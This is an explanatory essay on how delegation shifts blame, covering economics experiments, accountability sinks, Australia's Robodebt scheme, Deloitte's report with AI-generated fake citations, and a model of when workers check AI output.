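If delegating lowers the probability of an unfair split but one happens anyway, the delegate has all the responsibility and the principal has none. Nobody is responsible when no unfair split happens.

In the original game, 17 per cent of principals chose unfairly and another 22 per cent delegated to someone who did, so the probability of an unfair outcome was 39 per cent. Delegating raised it by one percentage point, to 40 per cent, and the delegate's unfair choice raised it by another 60 points, to 100 per cent. The principal's responsibility is therefore 1/61, or about 2 per cent, and the delegate's is about 98 per cent. Bartling and Fischbacher based their own calculation on what 32 other participants believed players would do, and got the same two figures.

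The measure accounts for 42 per cent of the variation in punishment across the games, twice as much as the inequality of the outcome. Intentions account for 29 per cent, and intentions and outcome together account for 37 per cent.

But 2 per cent seems far too low as a measure of the blame the principal deserves. That figure comes from comparing her with the average principal, who was about as likely to bring about an unfair split as a delegate was. She could have reduced the probability to zero by choosing the fair split. Measured from zero, delegating adds 40 percentage points and the delegate adds 60, so her responsibility is 40 per cent. The recipients gave her about a quarter of the total punishment, which falls between the two figures. The higher figure is easier to defend, because if a principal gambles with someone else's money, it is not much of an excuse that other people would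 have been just as likely to take it.

### Shared blame and chosen ignorance

People can also avoid blame without handing a decision to anyone. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, where they heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each student felt less duty to help because others shared it.

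*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Kuang, Dana and Weber, describes a game in which a player could take $6 and leave another person $1, or take $5 and leave that person $5. Most players who decided alone chose the equal split, according to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006). In another version, two players decided, and the other person got the bad deal only if both chose selfishly. Each player was then much more likely to choose selfishly, even though either could have prevented the outcome.

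When responsibility diffuses, the total shrinks. In Bartling and Fischbacher's original game, by contrast, blame moved from the principal to the delegate and the total hardly changed. Recipients took 5.02 points from the two together when the principal chose unfairly, and 5.27 when the delegate did. However, how responsible people feel may differ from how others treat them. In Hamman and colleagues' game, a principal and her delegate could each feel that the other was responsible.

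People can also avoid blame by choosing not to know whether their decision will harm anyone. In another version of their game, Kuang and colleagues hid what the third person would receive, so that taking the $6 might or might not do harm. Players could find out just by clicking a button, but many chose not to, and fair choices became less common. Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, designed to stop the experimenters from linking choices to individuals. The players may therefore have been protecting their opinion of themselves rather than hiding from an audience.

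The owner could handle the driver's absences in any of these ways. She might choose not to know why he missed his shifts by never asking. She might diffuse responsibility by sending his attendance record to three managers, each of whom waits for the others to look into it. Or she might shift blame by letting a consultant decide and telling the driver that it was the consultant's decision. These problems need different remedies. Putting one named manager in charge would help with diffusion, but not with blame shifting, where everyone already knows who made the decision.

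### When the principal keeps control

The delegates in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment had a real choice and gained as much from the unfair split as the principals did, so it is reasonable to blame them. The owner's consultant might be unable to refuse and have nothing to gain from the driver's dismissal.

Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, tested what happens when the delegate cannot refuse the role. The first player has the right to divide $10 between herself and a recipient who has nothing. She can use this right or sell it to an intermediary, who has $5 of his own and must buy. The intermediary must keep at least the price he paid and decides how to divide the rest. A fourth player, who has no stake in the division, can then reduce only the first player's earnings.

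If the first player sells the right for $10, the intermediary has nothing left to decide. The first player has $10, the intermediary still has $5 and the recipient has nothing, just as if the first player had kept the $10 directly. But the fourth player took an average of $4.30 from her when she sold and $5.22 when she kept the money directly. The difference was smaller for less selfish choices. When the first player made $9 and the recipient got $1, the fourth player took $3.59 after a sale and $4.00 after a direct choice. When the first player made $7, there was almost no difference.

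How much control the delegate has therefore matters a good deal. Using an intermediary who could do nothing reduced the punishment by about 18 per cent, compared with two-thirds in the game where the delegate was free to choose. The comparison is approximate because the games differ in other ways. But if people held principals responsible for what they bring about, a powerless intermediary should not have reduced the punishment at all. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure would give all the responsibility to a first player who sells for $10, because the sale makes the outcome certain.

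People still punished the sellers less when Coffman looked only at cases where the first player left $1 or nothing for the other two, and at participants who did not try to punish the blameless intermediary. He did this to check whether people had overlooked the intermediary's $5 and thought that selling gave a poor player a chance to earn something. The word "sell" may have made the arrangement sound like ordinary business. In a version without that word, the intermediary took the money from the recipient and passed it on. The loss for making $10 fell from $7.67 to $6.38, but only 24 people took part and there was no clear reduction at $8 or below.

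Involving another person does not always reduce punishment. In a further version, the first player could allow a third party to take money, and allowing it made no clear difference to how much she was punished. Coffman concludes that people judge an act more by the fairness of its direct consequences than by its overall fairness. An intermediary protects the principal by making the harm a less direct result of her act.

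None of these experiments asked participants whom they blamed. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objects that people may see nothing wrong with an unequal split of money, so taking points away may not express blame. Hill therefore gave participants short stories about a legislature that delegates policy to an administrative agency, and asked them to rate how blameworthy the legislature and the agency were. Participants blamed the legislature significantly less when an outcome came about through the agency than when the legislature brought it about directly, even when the agency was effectively powerless to change the outcome. Reading a story is less realistic than losing money, but Hill's study addresses the worry that the games measured something other than blame.

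A principal may also keep control by picking a delegate whose decision she can predict. Under the responsibility measure, this should protect her much less. Suppose everyone knows that delegates choose the unfair split 90 per cent of the time, and principals behave as they did in the original game. Before the principal chooses, the probability of an unfair split is about 67 per cent (17 per cent from principals who choose it themselves, plus 90 per cent of the 56 per cent who delegate). Delegating raises it by 23 percentage points, to 90 per cent, and the delegate's unfair choice adds the remaining 10. The principal's responsibility is therefore 23/33, or about 70 per cent.

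Bartling and Fischbacher did not test this prediction, since their principals could not choose among delegates. The real figure may well be lower, given how lenient Coffman's participants were towards principals with complete control. The prediction also assumes that onlookers know the delegate's record. The owner may know that the consultant she hires nearly always recommends dismissal, while the driver has never heard of him.

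### Outside the laboratory

Findings on choices that resemble everyday ones also fit the idea that people delegate to avoid blame. *Passing the Buck* (Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham, 2016) found that people were more likely to delegate a choice when it would affect somebody else than when it would affect only themselves, especially if the options were unattractive. If people only wanted to save effort, they should be just as keen to delegate choices that affect only themselves. They might be unsure what the other person would like, but that would also be a reason to delegate choices between attractive options.

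Elected politicians have more experience of blame than students do. In survey experiments, Dynes and Fox (2020) varied the decision that a large number of municipal officials were asked to consider. The officials were more likely to delegate or delay when an issue divided two groups of voters whose support they needed. Delaying a decision doesn't give it to someone better informed, which suggests that the officials weren't just looking for expertise. But they were answering a survey, and may act differently in a real vote.

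Some evidence also suggests that delegation shifts public blame away from politicians, as they hope. In media coverage of two contested European Union policies, from the financial crisis and the migration crisis, governments received a smaller share of the public blame when the body responsible was independent of them. This fits the laboratory finding that a delegate with a real choice receives more blame. However, other differences between the two policies could explain the result. Organisations can also obscure who made a decision, so that nobody is blamed.

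*Lucas Coffman*, a profile by the research organisation International Growth Centre, describes the case closest to the owner's. In experiments, people thought less badly of a firm that brought in an outsider to do the firing. The driver may be harder to persuade, because he knows who brought the outsider in.

Delegating a decision can shift credit as well as blame. Argenton and colleagues changed the game so that recipients could give up to seven extra points instead of taking points away. Recipients rewarded a principal more when she chose the fair split herself than when her delegate chose it. They gave some reward even after an unfair split, so not all of the points were thanks for fairness, but the differences in reward fit the responsibility measure. This supports the other half of Machiavelli's advice, that a prince should hand out favours in person.

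### Would she delegate if nobody could blame her?

When Bartling and Fischbacher removed the possibility of punishment and left everything else unchanged, delegation fell from 56 to 17 per cent. This suggests a test for real cases. The owner can ask herself whether she would still pay for the lawyer's letter if neither the driver nor anyone else would ever learn who had decided on the dismissal, and nobody would think worse of her for it.

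The thought experiment should remove blame but leave the legal risk unchanged. If the dismissal is unlawful, the firm may have to compensate the driver whatever people think of the owner, and wanting to avoid that is a good reason to seek accurate advice. An owner who doesn't know the law on sick leave would therefore still call the lawyer. She would have much less reason to hire a consultant to announce a decision she had already made.

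People in the test could still want to avoid blaming themselves. The 17 per cent who delegated when nobody could punish them gave up money, because they could have secured 9 points by choosing the unfair split themselves, and some of their delegates chose the fair one. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that delegating let these principals avoid feeling guilty for choosing selfishly or seeing themselves as greedy.

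*Estimating peoples’ dilution of responsibility through delegation* (Eberhard Feess and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned experiment that would put a price on avoiding responsibility for a selfish choice. Each of 780 people could pay for a chance to take £5 of a shared £6 instead of splitting it equally. In one stage, payment raises the probability of the selfish split from zero to 36 per cent. In another, it buys a match with a random person from an earlier study in which 36 per cent chose that split. The odds are the same and nobody can punish anyone, so if people offer more in the second stage, the difference measures how much they value having somebody else make the choice.

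Most people would find it hard to say honestly whether they are delegating to spare their own conscience. The decisions they keep for themselves may be better evidence of their motives. An owner who calls in a consultant for both pay rises and dismissals may simply value his judgement. If she uses him only for dismissals and announces the pay rises herself, she is probably trying to avoid blame. Her motive wouldn't make the decision wrong, since six in ten of Bartling and Fischbacher's delegates chose the fair split, but it is a reason to ask how free he was to say no.

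## Procedures and organisations in which nobody answers for the decision

The driver can at least argue with a consultant. If the office manager dismisses him under the personnel manual instead, he may have nobody to argue with. She can truthfully tell him that he has had three warnings and that the manual gives her no choice. The owner can truthfully say that she has never looked at his file. Whoever wrote the manual has never heard of him. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies calls such an arrangement an accountability sink.

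A sink requires a rule that replaces a decision somebody used to make by judgement, and complaints must have no way of reaching anyone able to change that rule. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes Davies insisting on the second condition, that the reactions of the people affected must not influence how the system operates. So a manual isn't a sink just because it is rigid or wrong. If the office manager could take the driver's complaint to the owner, and the owner then corrected the rule on sick leave, the firm would only have had a faulty procedure.

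People caught in an accountability sink often know exactly what went wrong, although the looser description of the book in Progressive Geographies' *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) emphasises that nobody can identify the source of mistakes. Martin Sustrik's essay *Accountability sinks* reprints Davies's example of an airline that gives a passenger's seat to someone with more frequent-flyer points. The gate attendant who tells the passenger cannot reverse the decision, and company policy doesn't let her fetch anyone who can. Passengers either shout at her, although she didn't make the rule, or go away angry, and the managers who made it hear nothing.

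Sometimes the only safeguard against a bad order is that a junior employee might disobey it. In April 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport from Beijing without import papers. The Dutch agriculture department ordered their destruction, and airport staff put them through an industrial shredder. The airline, KLM, later said that its employees had acted "formally correctly" but made an "assessment mistake". Davies argues that nobody can expect people to follow orders 99 times and then use their own judgement on the hundredth.

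Davies also proposes a law of accountability, under which people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This fits the gate attendant, but taken literally it would let her managers escape accountability by writing a rule and giving up the power to make exceptions. Nobody can now change what happened to the squirrels, yet the officials who gave the order still owe an explanation. It would be better to ask who could have changed the decision, or the rule behind it, while there was still time.

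### Many hands and numerical rules

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say which of them is responsible for the outcome. This can happen even when there is no fixed rule and the organisation reads every letter of complaint. Twelve committee members may each amend a policy slightly and end up with one that none of them would have chosen.

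Thompson judged each official's responsibility by what that official did, knew and could have done. He rejected both automatically blaming the person at the top and blaming only the organisation as a whole. On his view, one official's responsibility doesn't shrink just because others are responsible too.

Davies is more doubtful that blame can always be assigned. In his post *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, he discusses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. One explanation is that people at the contractor ignored warnings about how rubber seals behaved in the cold. Others are poor communication between the contractor and NASA, NASA's retreat from a rule of cancelling launches when in doubt, and competition for funding. Davies thinks all of these can be true at once, and that the question of who is really to blame may have no answer. That seems right if the answer has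 to be a single culprit, but Thompson's question about what each person contributed can still be answered at every level.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict numerical rules mainly when powerful outsiders distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, standardised its cost-benefit calculations while railways, electricity companies and rival agencies were attacking its projects. French state engineers also relied on calculations, but they had a more secure position and felt freer to use discretion.

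A numerical rule of this kind is not necessarily a sink. If officials publish the formula, their opponents can check the sums and dispute the assumptions, which they could not do with an engineer's private judgement. The rule becomes a sink when officials use it to end the argument, by treating any objection to it as an objection to arithmetic.

The difference affects what a firm should do. Putting one manager in charge of every dismissal deals with the problem of many hands, but the driver is no better off if that manager has to follow the manual. And if the owner bought the manual because former employees had accused her of favouritism, the kind of motive Theodore Porter describes, letting the manager depart from it may bring the accusations back.

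### The case for fixed procedures

A fixed procedure offers some protection against favouritism. Under the manual, an unpopular driver and the owner's nephew get the same warnings for the same absences. The manual also protects the office manager. If the owner dislikes an employee and wants him gone by Friday, the office manager can point out that the employee has had only one warning. For the same reason, most people would rather face a judge who has to apply published law than one who is free to rule as the mayor wishes.

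Sustrik accepts that procedures make organisations safer and more efficient, and that they preserve lessons from past cases that the people following them may never have heard of. But he claims that bureaucratic process is fundamentally a way of managing accountability and "not an efficiency measure". This goes too far, because one of his own examples is the checklist pilots complete before take-off, which they have reason to follow for their own safety, whether or not anyone holds them accountable.

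Sustrik also argues that less accountability is often a good thing. Tenure lets academics pursue risky research, and investors in new companies accept that most founders will fail. After a breakdown at Google, where he worked, engineers write "blameless" reports that describe the causes without accusing anyone, because people who fear punishment hide problems.

Sustrik gives the example of a collision at Los Angeles airport on 1 February 1991. An air traffic controller had cleared a jet to land on a runway where a small commuter plane was waiting, and 35 people died. When she realised what had happened, she went back to the control tower and told her supervisor which plane she believed the jet had hit. She later gave a full account at the official hearings. Nobody punished her, and she could have gone back to her job. He argues that another ground radar, or fewer side tasks for controllers,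 would do far more for safety than dismissing a controller with an average record for a mistake her colleagues could have made.

One reader objected that many of Sustrik's good examples show people who broke procedure and took responsibility, which is the opposite of what a sink encourages. Sustrik praises an emergency doctor in Las Vegas who handed the sorting of patients to a nurse after the 2017 mass shooting, although the textbook reserves that job for the most experienced doctor. If he had followed the textbook and lost more patients, the rules would have protected him. Sustrik also credits managers with shielding researchers at places like Bell Labs, and another reader objected similarly that those researchers were free because one identifiable person answered for them.

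The objection seems largely right, but the controller's case does support the narrower claim that someone can be spared punishment and still have to explain what she did. She gave a full explanation, and it reached people who could change how the airport worked, so the link that a sink breaks was intact. It is less clear that protection from punishment made her speak, because she went to her supervisor straight after the crash, when she had good reason to fear for her job.

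### Robodebt and the averaging rule

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, known in Australia as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. Catherine Holmes led a royal commission into the scheme, and the overview of her findings appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

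The department had long compared the income recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. It treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by checking the records, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for exact pay details. Under Robodebt, the department planned to deal with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly without an officer. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

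By law, a recipient's benefit depended on his actual earnings in each fortnight. The tax data gave only a total for a longer period, often the whole year, so the system divided the total evenly between the fortnights. Suppose the driver lives in Australia, earns A$26,000 between July and December, and then loses his job. From January to June he claims benefit and correctly declares no earnings. If his employer reported that he worked the whole tax year, the system divides A$26,000 by 26 and records earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If that is more than a recipient may earn before his benefit falls, the system calculates that the government overpaid him for six months and raises a debt.

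Income averaging gives the right answer for someone whose earnings never vary, but many people on benefits have irregular earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who wrote a report for the Commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

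### How the burden of proof moved

Before Robodebt, the department had to establish that a debt existed. Under Robodebt, it sent people an income figure and told them to correct it online. If they did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the system averaged the figure and raised a debt, in many cases with a 10 per cent penalty. People who confirmed that the annual figure was right could also end up with a debt, since nobody had warned them that the system would average it.

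Recipients might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Compliance officers had previously used legal powers to get pay information from employers, according to the overview in Tasmanian Times, but the expected savings now depended on keeping staff out of the process. Department staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. The debt notices did not explain how the system had calculated the sum.

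Many people never replied, in some cases because the letter had gone to an old address. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent made contact. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the pilot results implied that 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the first online version. Some of them may have owed money, but averaging could not show how much.

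### Who could have stopped it

Several people and institutions had a chance to stop Robodebt. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy, and Human Services administered the benefits.

| Date | Who could have acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services | Warned that averaging might not comply with the law |
| February 2015 | Minister for Social Services | Approved further work on the scheme after a briefing that the law would need to change |
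| March to May 2015 | Cabinet | Approved a proposal that left out averaging and said no new law was needed |
| 2015 and 2016 | Human Services | Launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots |
| From December 2016 | Ministers, after complaints from the press, charities and staff | Defended the scheme |
| April 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government | Reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law |
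| August 2018 | Social Services, after a law firm advised in draft that averaging was not permissible | Never had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser | Advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt |

In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court declared in a test case, *Amato*, that such figures could not establish a debt.

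Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, which cancelled a number of debts because averaging proved nothing about actual income. Human Services complied with the tribunal's orders in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It neither appealed nor changed the rule, and because the tribunal did not publish these decisions, other recipients could not learn from them. This closely fits what Davies describes, since even a successful complaint had no effect on the system.

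But the idea of a sink explains the early part of the story better than the later part. By January 2017, complaints were reaching ministers, who could change the rule. They had read about the wrong debts in the newspapers and received a detailed letter from the country's main body for welfare charities. The Commission found that the minister for human services knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices. It also thought the minister for social services should have asked for any legal advice his department had, the Goulburn Post reported.

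For years, ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report, which might have ended Robodebt, as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Commission found that the two departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office, and that Social Services had concealed critical information about the law. But the Ombudsman had seen the 2014 advice before he reported, and he chose not to publicly question whether averaging was legal. An outside check can therefore make things worse if the people under investigation control what the investigator learns, or if the investigator does not follow up his own doubts.

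Many people contributed to Robodebt, but people still made decisions about it: officials left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet, and ministers chose to defend the scheme when they could have suspended it. Thompson's approach suits this case well because a record of who knew what makes it possible to judge each person separately.

In 2020, the government announced that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$1,960 each, and write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. A proper explanation came only with the Commission's hearings. Holmes referred parts of her report to four bodies, including the federal police and the National Anti-Corruption Commission, according to The New Daily's *'Gross betrayal'* (2023).

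Some of the 57 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) would restore accountability for automated decisions. They include publishing the rules behind these decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and publishing tribunal decisions that affect other people. The report also recommends a legal duty on departments to assist the Ombudsman, which addresses the separate problem of concealment. The Commission recommended a clear path to review as well, but this would not have been enough by itself, because the department learned so little from the appeals it lost.

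### Who checked the Deloitte report

Another Australian welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, automates penalties for benefit recipients. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to check whether the system behind it was working as intended. Deloitte delivered its report in July 2025.

The report cited academic works that do not exist and invented a quotation from the judge in the *Amato* case, saying that the government cannot lawfully reduce a person's entitlements on an assumption without evidence. This is close enough to what *Amato* established to sound right to anyone who knew the case. But a journalist pointed out that the report placed the quotation in paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs, and gave the citation of an unrelated migration case.

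The department expected Deloitte to check its own work, and later wrote that it had paid for "the highest level of quality assurance". Emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025) show that its officials did look at the footnotes before delivery. On 1 July, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues", nine about broken links and three about page numbers. Someone had even noticed a stray space in the web address in footnote 63. But testing links could not expose the books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, because those references had no links.

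Deloitte had the duty to get the references right, and could easily have checked them. The same files contain a later check of each reference, probably by the department, with notes such as "unable to find" and "does not exist". Looking up each title is tedious, but it needs little knowledge of welfare law. A real source may still not support the claim attached to it. The journalist who contacted the department in August noted that Deloitte had mistitled a real article by Terry Carney and used it to justify a principle of system design, although the article argued against excessive conditions on benefits.

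The letters in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025) describe two uses of AI by Deloitte. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and it admitted that this had probably contributed to the errors. A language model may invent a missing page number or title when formatting a citation, so an expert needs to check this work even though it seems clerical. The department complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling it that AI was the cause. Deloitte acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

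An official tested the links, the department trusted Deloitte's quality control, and Deloitte let through citations that nobody had properly compared with the sources. In its letter about the corrections, Deloitte does not explain why its reviewers missed the errors. Chris Rudge of the University of Sydney, who had no role in the contract, caught them. Cyber Daily reported that he noticed fabricated references to his colleagues' work. Invented citations might have gone unnoticed in a field with fewer specialists, or in a report that the department had kept private.

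Rudge's complaint got results, so this was not an accountability sink. The department asked Deloitte for an explanation the day the journalist contacted it, and a corrected version appeared about six weeks later, uploaded "quietly" before a long weekend, according to Tadros and Karp (2025) in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. A national newspaper's interest probably helped. A benefit recipient with a doubtful penalty would have found it much harder to get an answer that quickly.

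The department demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the contract's value, and CFO Dive reported that Deloitte had refunded it. The refund settled their dispute over payment, on the ground that the final product had not met professional standards, but left open whether the rest of the report was worth paying for.

Deloitte maintained that none of the corrections affected its findings or recommendations. This may be true, since the review also drew on interviews, internal documents and an analysis of the code. The later check has a column headed "Deloitte reference", which lists suggested replacements for some of the missing sources. The suggested replacement for an invented article about choice and responsibility in social security is a real one about the structure of the information commissioner's office. If such different sources can support the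 same sentence, the sentence probably didn't depend on either.

People penalised under the framework were not parties to the contract and received none of the refund. They need to know whether the system applies penalties lawfully, which they cannot learn from a corrected list of references.

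## What it costs to check AI work, and when handing it over pays

Looking up every reference in the Deloitte report would have been dull work, mostly for other people's benefit. Many employees who use AI are in a similar position. They save their own time by handing work over, but most of the harm from a mistake falls on the employer, so they may check less than the employer would like. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this mathematically. It leaves out people's psychological reasons for not checking and assumes a worker who knows exactly how reliable the AI is and does whatever suits her best.

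### Three ways to do a task

Suppose the owner's office manager has to work out how much holiday pay the firm owes a driver. She can do it herself, pass on a language model's answer unchecked, or check the model's answer first. If she finds an error, she does the calculation herself.

Let p_w be the probability that she gets the answer right on her own, p_a the probability that the AI does, and s the effort she puts into checking, from 0 to 1. The chance that this effort exposes an error, if there is one, is φ(s). When she hands the task over, the final answer is right with probability

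p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w.

The AI is right the first time with probability p_a. If it is wrong, she has to notice the error and then get the answer right herself. If she doesn't check, φ(s) is zero and the probability of ending up with a correct answer is just p_a.

Writing p for the probability of a right answer, her payoff is

b_W p − ℓ_W(1 − p) − cost,

where b_W is what a right answer is worth to her and ℓ_W is what a wrong one costs her. If she does the task by hand, the cost is her own effort, C_w. If she hands it over, the cost is

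C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w,

which adds up the cost of running the AI, the cost of checking, and the cost of redoing the task when she finds an error. The firm's payoff has the same form,

b_I p − ℓ_I(1 − p) − ξ × cost,

but the firm has its own stakes, b_I and ℓ_I, and bears only a fraction ξ of her costs, for instance through her pay.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with p_w = 0.75, p_a = 0.65, b_W = 8, ℓ_W = 6, b_I = 14, ℓ_I = 12 and ξ = 0.3. Running the AI costs nothing and checking costs s. They picked these numbers to make the effects visible, so the results show what can happen and not how often it does. C_w can be anything from 0 to 5, depending on how efficient the worker is. Suppose it is 3. If the office manager does the task by hand, the payoffs are

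office manager: 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 3 = 1.5

firm: 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.6.

If she hands it over unchecked, they are

office manager: 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1

firm: 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9.

She gains 1.6 and the firm loses 1.7. The difference between a right and a wrong answer is worth 8 + 6 = 14 to her, so a ten-point drop in accuracy costs her only 1.4, while she saves 3 in effort. The firm saves 0.9 and loses 26 × 0.1 = 2.6. In general, handing over a task unchecked suits the worker better than doing it by hand when

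C_w − C_a > (b_W + ℓ_W)(p_w − p_a),

that is, when the effort saved is worth more than the accuracy lost.

### When she checks

The benefit of checking depends on the checker's skill. Huang and colleagues model the share of the AI's errors she finds as φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where s is her effort and α is her skill. With α = 1, full effort (s = 1) exposes two-thirds of the errors, and each extra bit of effort exposes fewer than the last.

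The AI is wrong 35 per cent of the time. Finding an error is worth 0.75 × 14 − 3 = 7.5 to her, because she has a 75 per cent chance of putting it right but must spend 3 on redoing the task. Her payoff is therefore

3.1 + 0.35 × 7.5 × φ(s) − s = 3.1 + 2.625φ(s) − s.

She should keep checking until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. With α = 1, that point is where

2.625 × 2/(1 + 2s)² = 1,

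which gives s ≈ 0.65. She then exposes about 56 per cent of the AI's errors, and the final answer is right about 80 per cent of the time.

| What the office manager does | Right answers | Her payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task by hand | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Hands it over unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Hands it over and checks as much as suits her (α = 1) | 80% | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| Hands it over and checks with full effort (α = 1) | 82.5% | 3.85 | 8.9 |

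So when the checker is skilled, both she and the firm are better off than they were without AI. The last row shows that she still checks less than the firm wants. Full effort would leave her worse off by less than 0.1 and the firm better off by more than 0.5, so the firm could pay her to check more and both would gain.

A weak checker, by contrast, may not check at all. At zero effort, the first bit of checking brings in 2.625 × 2α for each unit it costs. If α is below about 0.19, that is less than 1, so she makes no effort, even though a checker at this threshold could expose more than a quarter of the errors at full effort. If α is between 0.19 and about 0.37, she does some checking, but too little to bring the firm back to the 6.6 it had before AI arrived.

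### Why the switch is abrupt

In the model, the worker can hand over any fraction of her tasks. But her payoff rises or falls in a straight line with that fraction, so she always prefers to hand over everything or nothing. A tiny change in her circumstances can therefore switch her from one to the other.

Suppose a worker is so bad at checking AI output that checking isn't worth her while. If doing the task by hand costs her slightly less than 1.4, she does so and the firm gets about 7.1. If it costs her slightly more, she hands over everything unchecked and the firm gets 4.9. Huang and colleagues suggest that this abrupt switch is why accountability can fail suddenly when an organisation adopts AI. The previous year's careful work may give an employer no warning.

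The sharpness of the change depends on the straight-line assumption. When Huang and colleagues add a small extra cost that grows with the square of the fraction handed over, some workers hand over only part of their work and the jump becomes a steep slope. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty also makes the change more gradual. The conflict of interest remains in both cases. In a large organisation, where people and tasks vary a lot, total checking would probably decline more gradually than one person's.

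An improvement in a worker's checking ability, α, can also slightly reduce the firm's payoff. A worker who can do the task by hand at a cost of 1 does so as long as α is below about 0.35. Just above that, she starts handing everything over to the AI and checking its work with effort of about 0.75. The firm's payoff falls from 7.2 to 7.0, because handing the work over starts to benefit her at a lower α than it does the firm. Further improvement soon makes up the difference.

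### Better AI and bigger bonuses

A better AI can lower the firm's payoff too. The same worker, with a cost of 1 and little skill at checking, gets 3.5 from working by hand and 3.1 from handing the work over unchecked, so she works by hand. If only the AI's success rate changes, rising from 65 to 70 per cent, handing over gives her 3.8. She switches, and the firm's payoff drops from 7.2 to 6.2.

For this worker, the harm occurs only when the AI is right between about 68 and 74 per cent of the time. Below that range she doesn't use it, and above it the firm is better off than when she worked by hand. If the AI is more accurate than the worker and costs less, both she and the firm do better with unchecked delegation than with manual work. This matters because the default values assume that the worker is more accurate than the AI, which is no longer true for many tasks.

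More accurate AI doesn't remove the disagreement about checking. Suppose the AI in the holiday-pay example is right 90 per cent of the time. There are fewer errors to find, so the office manager now checks only if α is above about 0.67. If her α is 0.5, she doesn't check and the firm gets 11.4, which is more than in any row of the table, but the firm would get 12.0 if she checked with full effort. A fall in checking is therefore weak evidence that results are getting worse, and it may suit both sides or only one.

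The firm could try paying her more for right answers. Huang and colleagues consider moving one unit of the benefit of success from the firm to the worker, so that b_W rises to 9 and b_I falls to 13. A worker whose manual cost is 1.45 then goes back to doing the task by hand, which raises the firm's payoff from 4.9 to about 6.3. With a weak checker whose manual cost is 3, the bonus doesn't change how she works, so the firm's payoff falls by the expected cost of the bonus, from 4.9 to 4.25.

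Rewarding the checking itself is better targeted. A payment of 0.2 for each unit of effort lowers the skill level at which the office manager starts checking from 0.19 to about 0.15. But the firm has to be able to observe real effort, not just records of checking. A scheme that paid for records would have rewarded the official who left a record of testing the links in the Deloitte report. Training may be a better investment. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a worker who falls short of the firm's standard can usually reach it with less training by learning to check better than by learning to do the task faster, if both skills are equally hard to improve.

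In the model, a worker who believes that the AI is right 70 per cent of the time when the true figure is 65 is more likely to hand work over when she shouldn't. If her employer sets deadlines that leave no time to do the task by hand, she may give it to the AI without checking the result even though she would rather not, and the employer has in effect made the choice for her.

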